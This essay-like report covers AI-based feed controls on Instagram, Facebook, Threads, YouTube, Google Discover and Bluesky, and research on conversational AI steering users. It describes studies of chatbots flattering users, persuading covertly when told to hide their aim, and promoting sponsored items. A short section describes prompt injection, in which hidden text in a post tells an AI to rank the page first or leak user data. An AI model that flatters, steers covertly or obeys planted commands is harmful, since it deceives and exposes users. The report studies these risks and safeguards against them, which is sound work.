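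Facebook added its own version of Your Algorithm to the main feed and Reels on 13 October 2026. People can edit a list of topics or type what they want into a chat prompt. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people who press the older "Interested" or "Not interested" buttons on a post may also get follow-up questions about what they liked or disliked, which they can answer in their own words. Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

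Joan could now explain that she objects to the insult and not to the council, which "Not interested" alone doesn't convey. But the questions start from her reaction to a single post, as Compass's prompts did, so they may also miss her habit of reading such posts at bedtime.

Google Discover, the feed of articles and videos in Google's mobile app, also accepts corrections from a menu on each item. Google first tried this in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features, where people could specify topics, sources, formats or "vibes" and review the changes before saving them (Particle.news, *Google Tests 'Tailor Your Feed' Prompts for Discover on Android*). On 20 August 2026, Loew announced in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that the Google app would accept written requests within days and that the feed would remember them. One of Loew's examples asks for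 videos about weekend road trips, but no camping.

AInauten's *Google Discover is getting an AI chatbot-tuned feed* describes how Discover's chatbot confirms what a person has asked for, lists the kinds of content it will prioritise, and lets them add detail if it has the request wrong. Joan could catch an obvious mistake before it affected her feed. However, if the bot replied "local news without personal insults", she would probably agree and still not know what it would do with a satirical cartoon.

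Some items in Google Discover carry the label "You asked to see". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover With New You Asked To See Label* (2026) quotes the user who spotted the label and linked it to an internal pipeline for content based on earlier written requests. If that is correct, people can learn from the label how an item entered their feed, but not why it ranked where it did.

### Building a separate feed

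YouTube keeps its main feed and lets people build others beside it. It began testing a single prompted feed with some users in 2025 and offered one to signed-in American users in May 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*, reported YouTube's 23 September announcement that people would be able to save several. The rollout began on 22 October. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reports that users must be at least 13, live in the United States and use YouTube in English. In late November, Carson (2026) recommended the feature to Engadget's readers in *Want More Control Over Your YouTube Homepage?*.

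A user describes a topic, some channels or a mood, and can rewrite the description at any time. One of YouTube's sample prompts, "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes", includes a purpose, a type of video and a maximum length, which a list of topics could not fully express. The feed gets new recommendations while the user keeps using it, and expires after 30 days without use.

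Separate feeds stop a passing interest from taking over all of a person's recommendations. Someone who wants woodworking videos on Saturdays can avoid seeing them for the rest of the week. But the ordinary Home feed stays one tap away. Joan could build a calm feed about her town and still open Home at bedtime out of habit, because having a better option wouldn't make Home less tempting.

Videos that people watch in a custom feed enter their ordinary watch history and may influence what Home recommends. The feature works only with watch history turned on. Rijo found that people who pause watch history on mobile lose their custom feeds and the entire redesigned bar at the top of the app.

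Lazar and colleagues hoped that LLMs would make such surveillance optional. A program can find ten-minute meditations without using someone's viewing history, although the history might help it choose a teacher they would like. However, YouTube, which profits from this data, has made the history compulsory.

Bluesky's Attie is closer to the kind of agent that Lazar and colleagues had in mind. Bluesky already allowed custom feeds, but building one took programming skills (The Next Web, 2026). Attie is a separate, optional app that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. A person describes the posts they want, and "the coding agent builds the feed you described", according to Jay Graber, Bluesky's head of innovation (quoted in heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*). One sample prompt asks for electronic music from people in the user's network. The finished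 feed works in Bluesky and in any other app that uses the AT Protocol, the open technical rules behind Bluesky.

People can therefore take an Attie feed to another app, which none of the Meta or Google products described here allows. The same openness exposes their data. Attie can read a new user's interests and past conversations because the protocol shares them across apps, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky Launches Attie AI Assistant for Custom Feeds*. Other developers can presumably read them too. If Joan had spent her evenings replying to angry posts on Bluesky, anyone could use those replies to profile her, even if she never tried Attie. Chen (2026) reported in *Bluesky Attie AI Now Generates Games Polls and Websites* that the protocol's support for private data was still in early testing in October 2026, with a wider release planned by the end of the year.

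Many Bluesky users disliked Attie from the start. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, wrote that critics were apparently the vast majority, though people who reply to an announcement are not a fair sample. They were presumably objecting to the AI, since custom feeds were already popular enough for Bluesky to build on. In October, heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) noted that Bluesky was promoting Attie's latest features on X instead of to its own users. By then Attie could also research trends on the network and make polls, small games and websites. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) connects the research mode with Bluesky's slowing growth and search for revenue.

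### How close they come to eliciting values

| Product | Does it ask questions? | What a request can cover | Timing | What the user can read and change | Role of behaviour | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | No | Topics | Lasts three days | Their own requests | Weight against requests undisclosed | Meta, and the request is public |
| Attie (Bluesky) | Takes descriptions in a chat | Topics and people | Saved as a feed | The description they write | Attie reads past activity | Bluesky runs the app; activity is on an open network |
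| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | No, it shows its guesses | Topics, as of June | Until changed, if it works like CLEAR | A list of inferred topics | Supplies the guesses | Meta |
| Discover (Google) | Confirms its reading and accepts corrections | Topics and links; sources, formats and moods in the earlier test | Remembered for later visits | The bot's summary of the request | Inferred interests still count | Google |
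| Custom Feeds (YouTube) | No, but it suggests prompts | Topic, channel, mood, purpose, length | Expires after 30 days unused | The prompt | Watch history must be on | Google |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Sometimes, after a reaction to a post | Topics, and what they liked or disliked | Takes effect in the same session | A list of topics | Viewing and engagement still count | Meta |

Dear Algo is the furthest from a system that elicits values, since it applies a request for a few days and then discards it. Instagram's list at least shows people what the system has inferred, but it is hard to tell from a topic why someone cares about it. YouTube and Attie accept much richer descriptions, but people must already be able to write them, so the articulation gap remains.

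Facebook most clearly uses elicitation, because it asks people to explain their reactions. Discover ranks second because of its confirmation step. Popowski and colleagues' interviewer began by asking what the feed is for, but neither product does. A Facebook user could state a purpose in the chat prompt, but the announced follow-up questions are about posts the person has just seen.

The companies can reasonably argue that a short, easily revised request may serve most people better on most days than a long interview. Someone avoiding spoilers doesn't need an interview about their values, and people often prefer getting a direct answer to being asked a question. Long interviews can also produce over-specified feeds. This argument is weaker for Joan, whose problem is a habit she regrets, because she will probably never mention it to a system that waits for instructions about content.

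People can also read and change less of what shapes their feeds than it seems. On YouTube, they can read and change the prompt, but their watch history still influences recommendations. Facebook's language models use a person's answers alongside existing signals such as viewing and engagement, according to Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026). So Joan's list might contain only things she has approved, while her feed still reflects what she watched on the evenings she wanted to leave behind.

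### Mosseri's argument about agency

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, published an essay to accompany the June launch. In the essay, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces, he argues that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller". Academic critics have argued much the same, but it is an unusual admission from someone who runs one of the world's largest recommenders.

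TikTok always filled its main feed with posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. YouTube moved to this model in 2016, and X and Threads in 2023. Instagram put recommendations at the end of its feed in 2020 and began mixing them with other posts in 2021. The argument is that choosing whom to follow, which had been people's main way of shaping what they saw, gradually stopped working. The system still learned from what people tapped, watched and shared, but people had no good way to tell it what they wanted.

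Mosseri doesn't want to give up recommendations, because they help unknown creators find an audience and fill the gap left by friends' personal posts, which have moved to stories and private messages. People can't read the embeddings that ranking models use, but a language model can now label a cluster of similar posts in words, such as "men's fashion". The platform can then show people what it has inferred and let them correct it.

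In this history, people lost influence because platforms gave less weight to the accounts they followed, which a platform could do even with poor predictions. A system that predicts very well could still let people overrule it. Accurate prediction may add to the problem, since people who always have something tolerable to watch have less reason to look for anything else. Mosseri doesn't measure people's sense of agency, so we can't tell from his essay whether accurate prediction or the lower weight on followed accounts matters more.

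The essay also doesn't clearly distinguish between having agency and feeling that you have it. Mosseri thinks people are uneasy about social media partly because "the experience is happening to them". A readable list of topics might relieve that unease even if it had little effect on the ranking. The labels also describe the clusters only roughly. A cluster called "local politics" could contain both a budget report and an insult, and the ranking model can still treat them differently for reasons the label doesn't capture.

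Mosseri says that giving people more control is in Instagram's business interest. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that users still want a chronological feed of the people they follow. Making that the main feed would restore the tool whose loss Mosseri regrets, but people spent less time on Instagram when Meta tried a mostly chronological feed in 2020. Mosseri may be entirely sincere, but the company has started with Your Algorithm, which gives people control over recommendations without removing them and so threatens its business less than a chronological main feed would.

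Requests may also not affect advertisements. On Threads, Dear Algo changes ordinary posts, while ads run through Meta's personalised advertising system, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

Towards the end of the essay, Mosseri worries that if AI one day generates a whole app for each person, people will have no shared space. Lazar and colleagues have the same worry about agents. Mosseri is still optimistic, because many people listen to the same songs even though they have access to almost unlimited music. This comparison is not very reassuring, since people listen to the same songs partly because radio stations, charts and playlists put the same music in front of everyone. Apps made separately for each person might have nothing equivalent.

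### Usage, results and outside tests

The large figures quoted about these products mostly don't show how many people have written a request to a feed. In its August announcement, Google mentions more than 600,000 sources that people have selected, but they did so through Preferred Sources, a separate feature for picking favourite sites. Mosseri's "billions" of daily shares refers to Instagram recommendations of every kind. Bluesky's figure of 47 million users covers the whole network.

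Meta's Dear Algo announcement, Mosseri's essay, Google's Discover announcement and YouTube's help page give no figures for that. They also don't report how often the feed does what people ask, or whether people still like the result a month later. YouTube does tell creators that it is monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* noted that YouTube gave no projected figures when it launched the single feed, and Rijo found that it was still monitoring the effect in October. Those three measures matter a great deal to creators, but a feed could improve all of them and still leave viewers regretting the time they spent watching.

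Predictions of how many people will use Instagram's tool are only informed guesses. Social Media Today's reporter expected that people would not use it, but that its existence would quieten complaints anyway. That is plausible, given how few people used the older controls. Instagram seems to see the risk that people will ignore the tool. In late June, Mosseri showed prototypes that open Your Algorithm when someone pulls down the feed or swipes up on a Reel. Compass's users made most of their changes inside the feed, so moving Instagram's control there could make more difference than improving the language model behind it.

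Meta's engineers have published more about results in their papers on Shape Your Feed and CLEAR than the launch announcements suggest. Although the released products may differ from the versions the engineers tested, the results suggest that written instructions have a real but limited effect on a feed, and that some will fail.

The companies have also kept the weights private. Meta did not disclose how Dear Algo balances a request against other signals, or whether one request overrides another, and its Facebook announcement contains no formula. A low weight can leave posts in the same order as ranking by engagement alone, as in the worked example with Joan's four posts. Without knowing the weight, Joan couldn't tell whether the system had misinterpreted her request or had interpreted it correctly but given it little weight.

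SEO-Day's *Google Discover* (2026), an outside, AI-assisted analysis for search marketers, reports that a minority of the items in Discover came from searches based on what users had typed. These items came more often from niche websites and smaller creators, and were often articles that had hardly circulated in Discover before. If this holds up, written requests add new candidates as well as reordering the old ones, which is what someone with an unusual interest needs. The finding doesn't show whether the articles fitted the requests.

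Kaplan and colleagues' method for testing TikTok's buttons would also work here. Researchers could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, type a request into one account in each pair, and compare the feeds. YouTube would be a good place to start, because a computer can check whether a video is under ten minutes long, whereas people will disagree about whether it is calming. The researchers could then have the accounts watch long, noisy videos on Home and check whether the custom feed drifts towards them. They would have to repeat the test every few months, because a request that works now may stop working as the recommender changes. Meta warns that the models and signals behind Facebook's recommendations change frequently.

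## Evidence that a conversational system can steer its user

A conversation about what Joan wants should change her feed, but it could also influence her. Her agent might ask how much the council's waste of money bothers her, even though she has never said that it wastes any. It might praise her for seeing through the council's critics. It might recommend one local newspaper over another because the publisher has paid. Or it might decide what deserves her attention so often that she loses the habit of deciding for herself.

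These are examples of leading questions, flattery, undisclosed sponsorship and the gradual handing over of judgement. Not all influence is harmful, since a good question can also change someone's mind. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that a person would endorse after more reflection from drift under outside pressure or manipulation. Experiments can show that people changed, but they seldom show which kind of change occurred. Most of the experiments also used chatbots that argue about politics, give advice or sell things, all of which differ from a feed.

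### How far a conversation can move someone

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of their effect remained a month later.

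Much of the models' persuasive effect came from claims presented as facts. Models instructed to supply information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models given only a general instruction to persuade. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Personal information added less than half a point on average, which is only partly reassuring about Joan's profile. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models at most a person's opinion on the issue, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party. A year of conversations with Joan would contain much more. A recommender could also use her profile to choose what she reads and when, not just to tailor arguments to her.

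The researchers arranged the persuasive conversations in these experiments, but in ordinary use the subject might never come up. To find out how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly gave some participants a version that tried to change their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). For eight weeks, it argued against that view whenever the subject fitted the conversation, without announcing its aim. Everyone else used the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

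Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested topics on the home page. By the end, the share had risen to 60%. In effect, they created more openings by recommending content. Joan's agent would have an opening every time it chose an article for her.

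More openings might not have persuaded people, though. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument, and a month of one-sided articles might fall anywhere between the two.

Work on search engines comes a little closer to a feed. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-written summary among their search results moved towards the view it presented on a public debate. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. A recommender also controls placement, but most items in a feed come from other people and carry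 their names, whereas the system writes the summary's argument itself.

### Leading questions and suggested words

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes/no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Participants answered in a survey, in a scripted chat, or in a chat with a language model that agreed with their answers and elaborated on them. A control group skipped the questions. The researchers then counted how many of the five possible false memories people had.

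| How people met the misleading questions | False memories straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chat | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chat with a model that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so the chat format probably mattered little. The model's agreement seems to have mattered more, because the scripted chatbot asked the same questions without agreeing and produced fewer false memories.

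An agent could easily do the same to Joan. If she said yes to "a calmer, healthier feed", it might congratulate her on a thoughtful choice and add a sentence about well-being to her profile. Unlike a memory of a robbery, however, a half-formed preference may have no true version to compare it with. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on what people want from a feed. The nearest evidence is that Popowski and colleagues' participants often adopted their interviewer's suggestions.

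A system can shift users' opinions by suggesting wording, even if it asks them no questions. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2,582 participants), some people wrote about a social issue with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, and their attitudes moved towards that side. According to Scientific American, most participants didn't find the suggestions biased or notice that their views had changed.

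This resembles what happens when an agent drafts a profile and a person approves it sentence by sentence. Joan deleted the line about light entertainment because she knew she had never said it. She might have approved a subtler one and come to agree with it after reading it every month. Tastes may be easier to change than opinions on social issues, because people have fewer arguments ready to defend them. Or they may be harder to change, because people soon notice the mistake after an evening of dull posts.

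### Flattery

Language models tend to side with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all chosen because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51% of these cases, the models said the writer was not in the wrong.

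In a follow-up experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that was more willing to disagree. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering model were more confident that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers 9% higher.

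Another large experiment seems to point the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people various decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone or after talking to a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the decisions of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 SD closer together if they had talked to the model than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers before or during the experiment, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

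The two results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser. A biased adviser can still tell people something they hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their model more flattering, people converged less, but they still did not end up further apart than those who had no help. Quarrels may also be a special case, since they involve a person's view of their own character.

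The experiments' results conflict more directly on what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people want about as much flattery as current models provide, which would give companies little reason to add or remove any.

Convergence is not necessarily good in a recommender. Advice that moves two people towards the correct forecast of a share price helps them both. But if Joan prefers council news and her neighbour prefers canals, an agent that moves both towards the same mixture has reduced a real difference between them. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depended on personal preferences.

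Flattery could also make the profile inaccurate. If Joan asked for long essays on housing policy that she never opens, a flattering agent would praise her seriousness and record the preference without asking, as a frank agent might, when she last finished one.

### Undisclosed sponsorship

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on sponsorship, and also the closest to content recommendation. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of which they had randomly marked as sponsored. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

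| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

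Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference unless the model was instructed to persuade. With those instructions, all five models steered people about equally well. They praised the sponsored books, but praise was not clearly linked to success. Sponsored books did better when the model raised doubts about the alternatives, described them in only a flat sentence or two, or matched its pitch to the reader's stated interests.

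Being steered didn't seem to make people regret their choices. At the end they could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it whether or not a model had steered them. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that a model had tried to persuade. The sponsored books were a random fifth of a list of well-liked titles, so being steered probably did most readers little harm, and bad books might have been harder to promote.

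How well this applies to Joan's feed depends on how much her agent writes. An agent that only orders posts resembles the neutral chat, where putting sponsored books first hardly changed what people chose. But an agent that picks twenty posts from thousands has a stronger tool than ordering, because it can leave out the alternatives without having to disparage them. If it also explains its choices, it can use the kind of persuasion that worked on the readers. Joan could still be happy with the newspaper it chose, in which case a satisfaction survey would not detect the steering.

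### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model graded each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe".

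Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the model confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the model were even rarer. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software.

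Users usually asked for this. They wanted verdicts on a partner's character or a complete text message to send, and they rarely disputed the answers. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. An agent that learned from Joan's ratings might therefore learn to make her decisions for her.

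Sharma and colleagues hold that the harm in deference depends on whether people end up with judgements they would recognise as their own, as it does when a reader trusts a librarian. Their grading scheme rates a conversation as harmless if the model helps a person clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, so a good interview would be rated harmless.

The analysis treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show gradual change in any one person. Among conversations that users rated, the share of worrying ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been giving ratings by then. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. Models that remembered earlier conversations or used a survey of the person changed how participants sought advice and shared information, though five days is a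 very short time for a habit to form.

Choosing articles is usually less serious than ending a relationship, so a single mistake by Joan's agent would matter less. But the agent would choose articles for her every day, and she might never think of this as asking for advice.

### Who should run the agent?

Salvi and colleagues used the same five models in every kind of chat. The instructions determined whether a model helped shoppers neutrally or tried to sell to them, and whoever runs an agent writes its instructions. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar therefore want agents to be accountable to their users. They expect agents controlled by today's dominant platforms, or by companies trying to replace those platforms, to increase surveillance and make services harder to leave. They also call for open technical standards and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competing agents.

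Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, add that better technology will not solve the problem, because a system rewarded for advertising revenue and repeat visits will pursue them more effectively as it improves. They propose running the agent on the user's device, where it could take account of a calendar or a budget and share only the data a task requires. Two of them work for Huawei, which makes phones. An agent on a phone depends on the phone's maker, so this arrangement could move control from one large company to another.

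Platforms have a serious case too. They have evidence from other users and lower computing costs, and they can remove fraudulent posts before any agent reads them. Much of what Joan sees belongs to other people. Her friends shared their photographs with her through Facebook, and may not want them passed to the company that supplies her agent. A regulator might also find one large company easier to supervise than thousands of small agents.

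A platform could also argue that it would lose customers if it steered them, but customers can't leave over steering they don't notice. Velez and colleagues found some support for the platform's argument, since people with the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to see it as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. However, they used it about as much as everyone else during the experiment, and most of Salvi and colleagues' readers didn't notice any steering.

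#### Advertising

Running an agent costs money, and Salvi and colleagues describe how companies that earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" have begun trying it in assistants.

An advertisement beside the agent's answer doesn't have to affect the answer, as long as the model has no information about who paid. A conflict of interest arises when payment influences the model's instructions or the ranking. The agent then serves the interests of both Joan and the advertiser, and she cannot tell which of them a particular sentence serves. A subscription would remove much of the incentive to favor advertisers, but people who couldn't afford one would be left with the compromised version. Running her own agent would not automatically protect Joan, because a free app or one that earns commission has the same conflict.

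#### The profile, and the right to leave

A company that promised never to exploit the record of Joan's conversations could change its policy or be bought by a company that never made that promise. She would depend less on the promise if the record stayed on her own device.

Being able to move the profile would also give the agent's owner a reason to treat the user well. A profile in plain language is easier to move because almost any language model can use it. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used an AI model to have it summarize their preferences so that their new chatbot could use the summary. For some of those participants, the new chatbot spent eight weeks trying to change their minds, so being able to move a profile easily does not guarantee that the new system is safe.

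The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people take away data they have provided to a company, but guidance from European regulators excludes what the company has inferred from that data. Joan could probably take her own messages, but her right to the agent's conclusions about her is much less clear.

Access to Facebook matters as much as the profile. If Facebook admits only Meta's agent, an independent agent cannot read Joan's neighbourhood group, however well it serves her interests. If Facebook admits outside agents on conditions, their developers will have a reason to avoid displeasing the company. An agent that hid every advertisement might lose its access, and its developer would know that when deciding what Joan could ask it to do.

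### Instructions hidden in content

Outsiders can also steer an agent without owning it or paying its owner. A language model receives both its instructions and the posts it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in material the model will read. For example, a web page might contain invisible text with instructions for any AI to rank the page first or to copy information about the user into a link.

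The damage a planted command can do depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can see Joan's whole history and send messages could leak that history. A safer design would have a separate model read each post, with no access to her profile or the internet, and return only a short description. Another part of the system would compare the descriptions with her profile. A command planted in a post could still make its description misleading, but the model reading the post would have no private data to leak.

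This problem complicates the argument for independence. An agent that browses the open web on Joan's behalf will encounter more hostile text than one that stays inside a platform, and its developer may have fewer people to defend it. A platform can screen posts centrally, but it also decides what counts as manipulation.

Ordinary slanted writing is harder to stop because it contains no command to detect. Velez and colleagues note growing concern about attempts to influence the sources that chatbots rely on. They think such attempts might persuade people more than the covert instructions in their study did, but they did not test this.

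### Do the proposed safeguards work?

#### Disclosure

Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label added no information for almost all participants, because they already knew they were talking to a machine.

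A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it should conceal its aim. Seeing them cut the effect to 6.3 points. This is the strongest result for any safeguard here, although people saw the notice only once and might learn to ignore it if they saw it often.

Vaguer warnings have worked less well. Salvi and colleagues' "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference to what people chose. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Warning people in a banner that it might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure of themselves or more willing to make amends. Warning people before and after they used the biased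 autocomplete didn't help either, according to Scientific American.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is more encouraging. Warnings reduced attitude change by 1.8 points in one experiment and by 3 to 4 points in another, though the second result was only borderline significant.

Specific information may work better because people can act on it. Joan can't do anything with "This assistant may show sponsored content," but she knows which suggestion to discount if she reads "The Courier paid us, and the assistant has instructions to recommend it." She would still have to trust the company to disclose the real instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be legally binding and open to inspection.

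#### A profile that the user holds

No experiment here tests whether people are harder to steer when they hold their own profile, and there is reason to doubt that it would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues' models persuaded people while knowing almost nothing about them, and Salvi and colleagues' models learned enough to persuade people from a few minutes of chat about books. The good reasons for Joan to hold her own profile are privacy and the freedom to leave, but a company could still steer her through the conversation itself.

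#### Neutral questions

Language models can ask fairly neutral questions. *SparkMe* (2026) checked two AI interviewers for leading questions, which it defines as questions that introduce new content, build in an assumption or pass judgement on an answer. On a scale where 3 is best, both averaged more than 2.9, and only five questions in total fell into the lowest category. Another language model did the grading, and it may have missed some of the same problems that the interviewers did.

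Completely neutral questions would have to leave out examples, which introduce new content but which people often need before they can say what they want. Joan's agent could offer contrasting examples, such as a calm report and a funny but unkind one, and avoid praising her choice. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that dropping the praise would be worthwhile even if some questions still favored one answer.

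#### Outside audit

An auditor can find patterns that no single user could see. Few readers in Salvi and colleagues' study noticed the promotion, but it was clear across all the conversations. The models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 29 more even when instructed to hide the promotion. The researchers knew which books were sponsored, but an outsider would have to send the same requests from many accounts and look for books or newspapers that received suspiciously favorable treatment.

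Velez and colleagues also favour audits, arguing that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot says. But a recommender can steer by leaving things out. If Joan's agent never showed her a rival newspaper, its messages might all still be fair, so an auditor would need to see the articles it had rejected.
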